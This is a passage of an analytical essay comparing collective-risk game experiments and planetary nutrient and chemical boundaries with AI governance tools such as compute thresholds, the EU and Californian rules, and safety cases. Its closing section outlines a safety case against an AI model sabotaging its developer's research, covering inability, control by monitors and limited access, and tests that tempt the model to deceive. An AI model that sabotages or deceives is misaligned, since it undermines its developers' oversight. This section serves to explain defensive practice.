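Cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 to 20, as the formula predicted. The theory was less accurate about how many chips players would buy. It predicted that they would buy none beyond the dividing line, but at the widest range the most common choice was to buy ten, the number available at the cheap price. If ten players each bought ten chips, they would reach 100, which is only the bottom of the range.

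According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks countries will do too little unless uncertainty about the threshold falls to nearly zero. That conclusion depends on the size of the loss. In the formula, a loss of €95 would make each chip worth its price even with a range of 100, but Barrett and Dannenberg never tested a loss above €20. A bad enough disaster could therefore support cooperation despite wide uncertainty, provided the players believed in it and expected to suffer it themselves.

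### Unknown odds and late warnings

Players in these games at least knew the odds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) also tested groups that didn't, in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*. They used Milinski's design with 180 students, but a group that missed the threshold always lost 90% of its remaining money. Groups raised an average of €121 when they knew the threshold was €120. They raised €101 when it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240, and €83 when they didn't know the odds either. In that last version, group totals ranged from €26 to €118.

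The total dropped to €101, but this was close to the best total for the whole group in that version, about €100, because players have less left to lose the more they have paid. It was also much higher than the €40 at most that would be expected from self-interested players. Nobody can calculate the best total when the odds are unknown, but the players' own accounts suggest that trust had weakened. When the odds were unknown, 40% said they had paid less than they planned because others paid little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known.

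When the odds were unknown, the amounts that groups proposed poorly predicted what they later paid. Their first-round payments predicted their later payments much better. The group that finished with €26 had started with €6, and the one that finished with €118 had started with €14. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early payments were credible because they cost something. The correlation doesn't prove that early payments caused the later ones, since generous groups would pay more in every round.

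Late information about a threshold can still help if it is precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a similar game with 240 people at an Australian university. Halfway through, they unexpectedly narrowed the range of possible thresholds for some groups from $0–240 to either $84–156 or $108–132.

| What groups knew about the threshold | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
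|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning significantly raised payments in the second half of the game, but its effect on the chance of avoiding disaster was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each version. In an average group that received the precise warning, about $2 more from each player would have removed all the risk. Only two of these ten groups paid enough to remove it.

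Hurlstone and colleagues think that uncertainty about the threshold harms cooperation less in a repeated game, because their groups facing an uncertain threshold had a 42% chance of success and Barrett and Dannenberg's had almost none. Part of that difference comes from the ranges. The threshold in the repeated game could be anywhere from $0 to $240, so a modest total might be enough, whereas the range in Barrett and Dannenberg's game started at 100 chips, so 77 chips could never be enough.

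Players may also cooperate more if they can see one another trying to learn where the threshold is. In Stangenberg and Xu (2025), *You Know, So I Know!*, pairs of players faced a threshold that was equally likely to be low or high. They reached it 27% of the time without hints, 39% when each player could buy a private hint that was 90% accurate, and 50% when each could also see whether the other had bought a hint, but not the hint's content.

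In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to study a similar choice, and they name the spread of AI as one of the problems the model could describe. Information about the threshold helped groups succeed when it was cheap, but made success less likely when it was expensive. Sharing the information allowed cooperation to take hold at lower levels of risk. Honest errors in passing it on did little harm, but large amounts of deliberately false information brought cooperation close to collapse.

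### What this suggests for AI developers and states

An AI developer that delays a release is in a similar position to a player buying a €1 chip. The developer alone bears the loss from waiting, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. If developers knew that a particular step would cause a disaster, each would have a strong reason not to take it. But if the dangerous level could lie anywhere in a wide range, one more month of restraint by one company removes only a little of the risk. The company might decide that the month isn't worth it, even if it takes the danger seriously and would gladly accept a delay that bound everyone.

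The experiments also suggest that companies will adopt cheap safeguards and neglect expensive ones, as the players did with their chips. Companies may also announce ambitious goals. In the games, high proposals under uncertainty were often attempts to get other players to pay.

States that disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be might still cooperate if they agreed on what would cause it, but only if they all expect the loss to be much larger than the cost of avoiding it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the uncertain loss was never below €10, and a player's fair share of the 150-chip target cost €6. In Milinski's game, when the risk was 10%, the expected loss was small and most groups failed to reach the target, although they knew what it was. A government that thinks an AI disaster is very unlikely is closer to that case, and a better estimate of where the threshold is wouldn't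 be enough to persuade it to cooperate.

Most of the evidence comes from students playing for small sums. Schuch, Nhim and Richter (2025), in *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games*, ran threshold games outside the laboratory, in Cambodia, but no experiment can reproduce the stakes of a state that fears losing a war. The players in the main experiments were also equals. A company with most of the world's computing power might cut the risk substantially by acting alone, and would have more reason to do so than one player among ten. States can also sign treaties and punish each other, which the players could not do.

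Other differences make the AI problem harder. A player who refused to buy an expensive chip saved €1, but a developer that refuses to wait may also take customers from developers that wait. If each expensive chip also cost its buyer €1 in lost business, the widest range that could sustain cooperation would fall from 15.8 chips to 15 ÷ 1.95, or about 7.7. The games also add up everyone's contributions, so one player can make up for another who gives too little. With self-copying AI, a single reckless developer might cause the disaster even if all the others were careful.

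The experiments therefore can't show how likely AI developers are to cooperate. The argument about incentives is stronger evidence than the success rates because it doesn't depend on the players being students.

### Whether an agreed limit can restore cooperation

If uncertainty about the threshold's position is the problem, rivals could agree on a number and treat it as the threshold. The number would be partly arbitrary, but everyone would know it exactly. Suppose Barrett and Dannenberg's players faced a range of 100 to 200 and agreed to buy 150 chips. Disaster would still strike half the time, but after counting the cost of the chips and the returns on them, each player would be €9 better off on average than if nobody bought any. Agreeing on 200 would leave each player another €5 better off.

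The experiments give little reason to think that an agreement alone would hold. Hurlstone and colleagues told their players that the average proposal would be the group's agreed target, and groups facing wide uncertainty missed it. Players faced no penalty for missing the target, so agreeing on it did not change the value of each chip. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Milinski in which a compulsory halfway target made groups modestly more likely to reach the final one, but the final threshold in that game was known.

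Fear of an uncertain threshold doesn't hold players to an agreed limit, so the agreement needs a penalty. In the agreement on 150 chips, each player's share is 15, including five that cost €1 each. Each of those five is worth €0.20 to its buyer, so a player gains €4 by not buying them if everyone else complies. A fine of more than €4 would make this unprofitable. The stricter agreement on 200 would need a fine of more than €8, because each player's share would include ten of the expensive chips. If the players could enforce only a small fine, the looser limit would protect them better. Dannenberg and colleagues similarly warn that overly ambitious targets may do harm, and suggest choosing measures that are easier to enforce.

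Barrett and Dannenberg cite trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer as a penalty that worked, because countries lost more by staying out than they gained. States could similarly deny advanced chips or market access to developers that break an agreed AI limit. None of these experiments tested a fine for crossing an arbitrary limit while the real threshold remained unknown, so the case for such a fine rests on the incentives and on treaties in other fields. The fine also requires rivals to be able to see when someone has crossed the limit. The games displayed every player's contribution on a screen, but an AI company can keep a model's abilities secret for months.

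## Nutrient boundaries and compute thresholds: choosing what to measure

People can enforce an agreed limit only if outsiders can measure what it limits. This favours measuring inputs, such as tonnes of fertiliser or computing operations, because they are usually easier to observe than harm. The planetary limits on nitrogen and phosphorus show what can go wrong when one global input is used as a proxy for many local harms.

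### How the nutrient limits changed

Crops need nitrogen and phosphorus, which farmers add as fertiliser. Some of it washes into rivers, lakes and seas, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, they use up the oxygen in the water, a process called eutrophication. Phosphorus comes from mined rock. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, but plants can't use it until factories or bacteria "fix" it in a reactive form.

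In 2009 Rockström and colleagues treated human nitrogen fixation as "a giant valve" and proposed limiting it to 35 million tonnes a year, when industry and farming were fixing about 120 million. The paper's text describes this limit as about a quarter of what people fixed, but its summary table describes it as about a quarter of what nature fixes on land. The two descriptions roughly agreed because human and natural fixation were similar, but they would diverge as human fixation grew. Rockström and colleagues tied the limit to a general weakening of ecosystems and called it "a first guess only".

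For phosphorus, the researchers had a much more specific disaster in mind. In the distant past, much of the deep ocean sometimes lost its oxygen, which may explain some mass extinctions at sea. Modelling suggested that an inflow of phosphorus only 20% above the natural rate could have caused this if it lasted long enough. But the process is so slow that people probably couldn't trigger it for over 1,000 years. In the researchers' own model, ten times the natural inflow for 1,000 years raised the oxygen-starved share of the ocean from 14% to 22%. They set the limit at ten times the natural rate, or about 11 million tonnes a year. People were adding about 9 million, which was within the limit.

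Carpenter and Bennett (2011), in *Reconsideration of the planetary boundary for phosphorus*, looked at lakes and rivers instead of the ocean because they are far more sensitive. They calculated limits for phosphorus entering fresh water, added to soil and already stored in soil, and found that the world exceeded all three. The world was therefore safely below the phosphorus limit or well above it, depending on whether the aim was to protect the ocean or fresh water. Townsend and Porder, in *Boundary issues*, accepted that there were defensible reasons to focus on the ocean, and welcomed the research that setting targets had provoked into whether those targets were right.

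Wim de Vries, a nitrogen researcher at Wageningen University, and several colleagues replaced the nitrogen guess in 2013. They calculated how much nitrogen people could fix without exceeding the concentration that surface water can tolerate. The strictest water quality standard gave a limit of 62 million tonnes a year. They also found that 35 million tonnes was too little to grow the food people need.

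In the 2015 revision of the framework, Steffen and colleagues adopted de Vries's group's limit of 62 million tonnes of nitrogen. They kept the ocean limit for phosphorus and, based on Carpenter and Bennett's work, added a limit of 6.2 million tonnes for phosphorus in fertiliser spread on erodible soils. As a check, they multiplied the 6.2 million by the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in crops, about 11.8 to 1. The result was 73 million tonnes of nitrogen, reasonably close to the 62 million that de Vries's group had reached independently. Richardson and colleagues kept all three limits in 2023.

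| Edition | Nitrogen fixed: limit (level then) | Phosphorus reaching the ocean: limit (level then) | Phosphorus spread on farmland: limit (level then) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 35 (about 120) | 11 (about 9) | None |
| 2015 | 62 (about 150) | 11 (about 22) | 6.2 (about 14) |
| 2023 | 62 (190) | 11 (22.6) | 6.2 (17.5) |

All figures are in millions of tonnes a year. Human nitrogen fixation fell from 3.4 times the limit in 2009 to 2.4 times in 2015, even though people were fixing more nitrogen. The limit for phosphorus flowing into the ocean stayed the same, but the reported flow went from just under the limit to twice the limit. The actual flow almost certainly didn't double in six years, so most of that change must have come from a new estimate.

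The 2015 revision calls the farmland limit of 6.2 million tonnes "regional", although it is a world total. The limit is meant to prevent regional harm, and the paper warns that the effects depend on where farmers spread the fertiliser.

### The Breakthrough Institute's objection

The Breakthrough Institute published its critique shortly before the 2012 Rio+20 summit, where governments were considering whether to endorse planetary boundaries. In *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*, Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist (2012) argued that six of the boundaries have no planetary threshold of their own: land use, biodiversity, nitrogen, fresh water, airborne particles and chemical pollution. They wrote that nothing different happens once these limits are crossed, so a stricter limit just means less damage, and science alone can't determine how strict it should be.

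Their objection to a global cap doesn't depend on thresholds. Fertiliser made much of the past century's growth in food production possible. Farmers in some countries use so much that it poisons groundwater and creates dead zones along the coast, while in much of Africa more fertiliser would bring large benefits. Using less in Africa wouldn't help an overloaded lake in another region. The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Planetary Boundaries* contrasts China, which has too much fertiliser, with Rwanda, which has too little.

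Suppose two regions can each absorb 50 units of nitrogen a year, so the global limit is set at 100. One region uses 90 and the other 10. The total is within the limit, but the first region's lakes are dying and the second region's harvests are poor. If both regions cut their use by a fifth, the total falls to 80, but the first still uses far more than it can absorb and the second grows even less food. Shifting 40 units from the first region to the second would leave both within their limits without changing the total.

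Nordhaus and colleagues also objected to counting the same harm twice. Nitrogen affects the climate partly through nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, but the climate already has its own boundary. Societies might find it cheaper to cut carbon dioxide than fertiliser, and a separate limit on nitrogen removes that option.

Their most damaging example is the 2009 freshwater limit. By their reconstruction, the calculation starts with the 40,700 cubic kilometres of water that rivers carry each year. It subtracts remote rivers such as the Amazon (7,733) and floodwater that is hard to capture (23,967), then adds the water that reservoirs hold (3,500), which leaves 12,500. The limit is 40 per cent of that, or 5,000, minus a margin of 1,000, which gives 4,000. If engineers built dams that captured another 2,500 cubic kilometres, the same calculation would raise the planetary limit to 5,000, even though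 the dams would not make any river healthier.

The report goes too far in claiming there is little evidence that crossing any of the six limits would leave people worse off overall. It relies partly on the fact that human welfare has risen for decades while many ecosystems have declined. This shows that people have gained more than they have lost so far, but we can infer little from it about whether another tonne of fertiliser in an already polluted region would do more good than harm.

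### Does local damage add up?

Jonathan Foley, a co-author of the 2009 paper, told the journalist Keith Kloor in *About Those Tipping Points* that the report rested on "two or three straw-man arguments". Rockström gave a fuller answer in *Addressing some key misconceptions* (2012). The defence, as in the later biodiversity dispute, was that the framework includes no claim of a planetary tipping point for such processes, but that enough local tipping points at once become a global concern because they cause hardship in many places and can feed back on the climate or the water cycle.

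In his reply, Rockström describes the concept as "void of policy assumptions" but also says that where to put a boundary is a social choice, and he doesn't reconcile the two claims. The nitrogen limit nearly doubled once researchers chose a particular harm and standard of water quality, which fits only the second claim.

In *Nature*, four researchers answered a similar critique by the geographer Simon Lewis. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary boundaries are valuable for policy* (2012), they wrote that the boundaries were a bid for "adaptive governance at multiple scales", not a call to negotiate fixed global limits. They added that trade drives much nitrogen pollution, so a region can't always solve its problem alone. In Scientific American's *Walking the Line*, Foley also said it would be good to have local and regional boundaries as well as global ones.

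That concedes much of the practical objection. Murky lakes in two different countries are separate problems, and together they create a further problem only if something links them. Trade and greenhouse gases do link them, but the total tonnes of nitrogen fixed worldwide doesn't measure either link well.

The best reply to the Breakthrough Institute came ten years later, when Schulte-Uebbing and colleagues (2022) built a global limit from regional ones in *From planetary to regional boundaries for agricultural nitrogen pollution*. They calculated how much surplus nitrogen (the nitrogen farmers add beyond what the harvest removes) each farming region could release before damaging its land, surface water or groundwater. The regional limits added up to 43 million tonnes a year, compared with an actual surplus of 119 million in 2010. The combined limit rose to 57 million if regions below their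 limits used more fertiliser to improve their harvests.

Their results support both sides. Some regions should use more nitrogen, as the Breakthrough Institute said. But at current farming efficiency, even the best distribution of fertiliser would leave the world over the limit. A global total can therefore show whether redistribution could solve the problem, provided it is the sum of locally meaningful limits.

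Schulte-Uebbing and colleagues also moved the measurement closer to the harm, from fertiliser use to the nitrogen left over after harvest. Suppose two farmers each spread 150 kilograms of nitrogen on a hectare, and one harvests crops containing 120 kilograms while the other harvests crops containing 60. They have used the same amount of fertiliser, but the second has three times as much nitrogen left over to pollute the water. *Can Our Global Food System Meet Food Demand within Planetary Boundaries?* likewise argues that nitrogen loss is a better indicator than fertiliser use. But losses are harder to measure than fertiliser sales, because a government has to estimate them with a model or a great many water samples.

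Changing the indicator doesn't remove the conflict with food production. That study combined every measure it considered and still found that nitrogen losses and fertiliser use exceeded their limits. *Taking planetary nutrient boundaries seriously* (Kahiluoto, Kuisma and colleagues) found that the need to reduce excessive nutrient flows constrains the food supply more than phosphorus reserves or population growth do.

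### Why lawmakers count operations

Like fertiliser, training compute is a measurable input whose effects depend on how it is used. The law sets the same compute threshold for every developer.

A developer whose model passes the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

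Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the case for this measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More computation has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can calculate the amount before training begins. For most language models, the number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. That comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Tests of dangerous abilities, by contrast, need a model to test.

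Large amounts of computation are also hard to hide. A chip that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and achieves 40% of that in practice, completes about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in three months. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time would take about 32,000 such chips, which somebody has to buy, house and supply with electricity. A developer would find it much harder to conceal these chips than to deliberately make a model do badly on a test.

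The DeepSeek example also shows the weakness of the measure. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. R1 was built on V3, which had used a third of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, had argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work.

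### How computation drifts away from risk

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations will take a ninth of that, about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, two years later. A new model with the same ability, which California's law would have covered two years earlier, would then be well below the state's threshold and only just above the EU's.

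*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a nearly threefold reduction each year.

| Halving time | Fall in a year | Operations needed after two years for an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> |
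|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The last row assumes that progress is twice as fast as the central estimate. That may be closer to the current rate, since METR found a similar speed-up at Anthropic. But METR's figure and the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss both reflect improvement from all causes, including extra computation, so neither cleanly measures how quickly the required computation is now falling. At the two faster rates, the computation required for the ability would also fall below the EU's threshold within two years.

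As farmers learn to waste less fertiliser, each tonne of nitrogen does less damage, so a fixed limit on fertiliser gradually becomes stricter than it needs to be. A fixed limit on computation instead becomes too lax, because each operation yields more capability as methods improve.

A threshold on training also leaves out the computation used to run a model. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, or produce many answers and choose the best. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that some techniques could cut training computation about tenfold while increasing the computation for each run by somewhat more than tenfold. On that basis, a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could match one trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> if it used perhaps 20 times as much computation on each answer. SB 53 would cover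 only the larger model. The cost of the extra computation would deter someone with millions of customers, but not necessarily a criminal group that needs one good answer. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar point.

Ranking models by training compute can misorder their capabilities, even within a single company. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

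### Revising the number

Regulators could keep updating the threshold, but updates can be slow. The European Commission can amend its figure without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, but changing it would take new legislation. The planetary nitrogen limit was revised after six years and has stayed at 62 million tonnes for the eleven years since. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a compute threshold left unchanged for six years would be wrong by a factor of 729.

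Legislators would also have to decide which way to move the threshold. A threshold meant to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon must fall as methods improve, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models must rise as developers train larger ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used for the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Starting from 10<sup>26</sup>, two years of change would lower the first threshold to about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and raise the second to about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, roughly 180 times the first.

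Phosphorus researchers faced the same choice between the deep ocean and the lakes, and the EU and California have chosen differently in their laws. The EU defines the capabilities it is concerned about relative to the most advanced models, which points to a threshold that rises over time, while California defines catastrophic risk by deaths and dollar losses, which points to one that falls. Both concerns are reasonable, but a single threshold cannot address both for long.

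Lowering the threshold over time would also remove the advantages of measuring computation. If efficiency tripled every year for four years, an ability that once took 32,000 chips three months to train would take about 400 chips for the same time. Many universities and small companies could assemble 400 chips, so the law would cover far more developers, most of them harmless, and a malicious one would be much harder to spot.

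### Limits for particular uses

The nutrient scientists' second remedy was to set limits where the harm occurs. For AI, a model's use usually matters more than its location. The revoked US executive order set one limit based on use. Its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The reasoning was that a small specialised model might be as dangerous in biology as a much larger general one.

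Use-specific limits spare developers whose models pose little danger, as regional nitrogen limits spare farmers on poor soils. They work less well for general-purpose models, because a developer can't know every use in advance and a customer can retrain a model for a new one. National limits also can't contain AI the way regional limits contain fertiliser, because people can copy a published model to any country within hours, while nitrogen spread in one river basin mostly stays there or flows out to its coast. A state that sets a strict limit for its own developers may still suffer harm from models trained under a looser limit elsewhere.

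### Using several indicators

Regulators could combine compute with test results, the number of users or access to dangerous tools. Hooker recommends an index of several measures, and scientists have proposed a similar approach for chemical pollution. The benefit depends on how regulators combine the measures.

Suppose three measures each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

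| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 20% | 10% |
| Flag a model if any of the three is positive | 0.8% | 27% |
| Flag a model only if all three are positive | 49% | 0.1% |

Real errors would overlap, since a new training method could make a model look weaker on several indicators at once. The first combined rule would therefore miss more than 0.8%, but the direction of the effect would be the same. SB 53 uses the stricter combination for its heaviest duties, which apply only to developers with both large amounts of computation and high revenue. This protects small companies from paperwork, but a poorly funded laboratory with a dangerous model is exempt from those duties however much computation it uses. The EU is closer to the looser combination. Passing 10<sup>25</sup> operations creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a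 developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model below that level on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

The EU's approach seems better for dangers as severe as an engineered disease, where missing a dangerous model does far more harm than running an unnecessary test. It also uses computation as a first filter, the role Koessler and colleagues gave it. But the Commission can designate a small model only if it learns what the model can do, so developers below the threshold would need to run a few cheap tests for the most dangerous abilities and report the results, much as a farmer might test a nearby stream as well as keep the fertiliser receipts.

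## The novel entities boundary and AI safety cases: limits on what has not been tested

Nobody has tested most synthetic chemicals, and in 2022 a group of scientists argued, largely for that reason, that the world had crossed another planetary boundary, the one for "novel entities". On their argument, people crossed it by making new substances faster than they could check them, whereas they cross the nitrogen boundary by adding too much nitrogen. The novel entities boundary is therefore the closest match among the planetary boundaries to the safety-case triggers in AI policy, which can oblige a developer to act because evidence is missing.

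### A boundary with no natural baseline

Rockström and colleagues included chemical pollution among their nine processes in 2009 but set no limit for it. The 2015 revision renamed it "novel entities", a category that also includes engineered materials, modified organisms and natural elements, such as heavy metals, spread by people. Boundaries are usually set by starting from Holocene conditions, but those were of little use here. Bethanie Carney Almroth, an ecotoxicologist at the University of Gothenburg, explained in Mongabay's *We've breached Earth's threshold for chemical pollution, study says* (2022) that most of these substances did not exist then, so their background level is zero.

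In *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues looked for a control variable that was measurable, clearly linked to effects on the Earth system, and broad enough to cover the whole problem. None of the seven candidates they considered had all three qualities. Total chemical production is fairly easy to add up and covers everything, but a tonne of one chemical may do far more harm than a tonne of another. Toxicity in rivers is much more directly linked to harm, but reliable data exist for relatively few substances.

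Persson and colleagues therefore compared the pace of production with the pace of assessment. About 350,000 chemicals and mixtures are on the world market, and companies registered nearly 70,000 of them within a decade. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies had registered over 12,000 substances made or imported in quantities above a tonne a year, excluding those used only to make other chemicals. After more than ten years, regulators had assessed or begun to assess about 2,400. At that pace the rest would take at least another 40 years, even if nobody registered anything new. They concluded that people leave the safe operating space when they make and release these substances faster than the world can assess and monitor them.

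### "Not a planetary boundary, but a societal boundary"

Jan Kunnas, a researcher at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, agreed that the world had probably exceeded the safe limit for novel entities but denied that anyone had shown it. *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space”* (Kunnas, 2022) argues that the comparison measures how well societies screen chemicals, and is therefore "not a planetary boundary, but a societal boundary".

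A simple case supports him. If governments hired ten times as many assessors, assessment might overtake production and the world would return to the safe operating space with the same chemicals in its rivers. The number of untested substances is also a poor guide to harm. Persson and colleagues themselves cite a modelling study of more than 12,000 chemicals in over 22,000 European water bodies, in which 15 compounds accounted for nearly 99.5% of the toxic pressure. A regulator could assess thousands of chemicals without assessing any of those 15. But nobody could have identified the 15 without data on the others, which is the best argument for treating untested chemicals as a problem in themselves.

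Kunnas proposed a moratorium on new chemicals until regulators had cleared the backlog. Assessment would then sort each substance into one of three groups: probably safe, a threat to an existing boundary, or a new kind of threat that needs its own boundary. The "novel entities" category would eventually be empty. At the pace of REACH, the moratorium would last decades. Kunnas suggested speeding up the work with "read-across", in which assessors predict a chemical's toxicity from data on structurally similar ones.

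In *Response to Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space”* (2022), Persson and colleagues accepted that they had not located a quantitative boundary and called finding a single one "an intractable problem". They also pointed to changes scientists have already observed around the world, so their case did not rest on the backlog alone. Kunnas wanted to empty the category, and they replied that they were "not calling for zero production". That partly misses his point, since he wanted to empty it mainly by assessing what was in it. Their better answer was that inventors will keep making new substances, so there will always be some that nobody understands yet.

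Kunnas was right about the name, but the name matters less than he thought. It is sensible for a society to limit how much untested material it puts into use, even if the limit belongs to its institutions and not to the planet. Because the limit is institutional, however, crossing it is weak evidence of how close any physical danger is.

### A limit of zero

In 2023 Richardson and colleagues gave the novel entities boundary a numerical limit of zero. They reasoned that the only truly safe operating space is one without these entities, or at least without any that scientists have not fully characterised.

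In *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (July 2026), Jahnke, Bai and colleagues call a limit of zero unattainable and undesirable because people depend on synthetic materials. Six of the 20 authors also co-wrote the 2022 paper that declared the boundary crossed. Jahnke and colleagues accept that zero follows logically from strict precaution, but they think it is inconsistent with the rest of the framework. The climate boundary, for example, is 350 ppm of carbon dioxide, while the pre-industrial level was about 280, so the framework allows some departure from the Holocene. If the climate boundary were set the way Richardson and colleagues set the one for novel entities, it would be 280 ppm.

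A limit of zero also shows progress poorly. Human nitrogen fixation was about three times its limit in 2023, and a cut would lower that multiple. An overshoot can't be expressed as a multiple of zero. If regulators reduced the share of untested chemicals from 80% to 1%, the world would still be over the limit, and its status on the chart would not change.

Jahnke and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of precaution. Pure precaution means "safe from the unknown", and since something always remains unknown, it leads to zero. Operational precaution accepts a workable amount of uncertainty and tries to keep the combined stress on the Earth system below a level that would weaken it. To track that stress they propose three sets of indicators:

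- **Pressure:** how much people extract, make and throw away, and what share of it is very persistent.
- **State:** how much has built up in the environment, especially in remote places such as polar regions and the deep sea.
- **Impact:** what the mixture does to living things. Technicians can expose cells to a sample of river water and measure the effect of everything in it, including compounds that nobody has identified.

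Pressure indicators give the earliest warning and the most room to prevent harm, but they are the furthest from the harm. Impact indicators are the reverse. The proposal is more usable than a limit of zero, but it contains no numbers yet. Until somebody decides how much uncertainty is "workable", nobody can say whether the world is inside the boundary.

### One family of chemicals at a time

Another option is to set limits only for substances that scientists know well. *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* (Cousins, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) did this for PFAS, a family of thousands of very persistent fluorine compounds. It covered only the four compounds with enough data. It compared the levels of these four in rain, soil and surface water with official safety guidelines, and found that levels in rain often exceeded the guidelines even far from any factory.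 On the Tibetan Plateau, the median level of one compound, PFOA, was 55 picograms per litre, about 14 times the limit that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised for drinking water in June 2022.

That result depends heavily on the date of the guideline. Until that month, the agency had advised a limit of 70,000 picograms per litre for PFOA and a related compound combined. The PFOA in Tibetan rain was less than a thousandth of that. The agency lowered its limit after new studies linked far lower doses to a weaker vaccine response in children. An older guideline in West Virginia was 37.5 million times as high as the 2022 one.

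The 2022 advice of 4 picograms per litre was also lower than laboratories could normally detect. Cousins and colleagues put the detection limit of a good research laboratory at about 80, so a water company could not have proved that its water met the advice, even if the water was perfectly clean. In 2024 the EPA set a health goal of zero for PFOA and a separate, enforceable limit of 4,000 picograms per litre. That limit is roughly the lowest level that laboratories could measure reliably, and it is well above the level in Tibetan rain.

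The Netherlands learned the same lesson with more disruption. In 2018 its infrastructure ministry ruled that soil moved by builders must contain no more than 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of either of two PFAS compounds. Researchers had found typical levels of 0.12 for one compound and 0.47 for the other in soils around the world with no local source of pollution. The rule halted 70% of building projects that involved moving soil. Builders protested, and the government relaxed the rule.

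Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026), in *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*, still recommend separate boundaries for well-understood pollutants, because scientists can trace where each one comes from and what it does. This makes the limits much easier to defend, but it also means they protect people only from known dangers.

### What screening missed

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) show how much that leaves out. By the usual tests they were excellent chemicals, and Kunnas recounts that they were non-toxic, non-flammable and non-corrosive. By 1974, manufacturers had sold them for about 40 years for uses such as refrigeration and aerosol sprays. That year, the chemists Mario Molina and Frank Rowland showed that ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere could break CFCs apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls CFCs, took effect 15 years later.

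More toxicity tests would not have revealed the damage CFCs do, because it happens in the stratosphere and has nothing to do with poisoning. CFCs reach the stratosphere because they are so stable, which is also why they seemed harmless on the ground. Each substitute solved the problem people had in mind at the time, but some turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and newer ones break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent compound that now builds up in water.

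Still, the biochemist P. Goldman raised the alarm before anyone knew about the damage to the ozone layer. In a 1972 paper that Scheringer and colleagues quote, he warned that compounds with such stable carbon–fluorine bonds were a potential threat to the environment. He couldn't say what the harm would be, but he could see that any harm would be widespread and hard to undo. Scheringer and colleagues draw a general rule from this to avoid persistent chemicals wherever possible, even if they seem non-toxic. Screening for persistence doesn't require anyone to imagine the harm in advance.

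### What a safety case contains

A safety case for an AI model begins with a claim, for example that the model will not sabotage its developer's research. The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the frontier safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, lists what a convincing case about sabotage would probably include:

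- **Inability.** The model cannot do it. Testers might ask it to hide a fault in a program and find that reviewers always catch the fault.
- **Control.** The company would stop it. People review the code, each AI agent can reach only a few systems, and monitors watch what it does.
- **Inclination.** The model would not try. It shows no tendency to deceive or manipulate in tests designed to tempt it.

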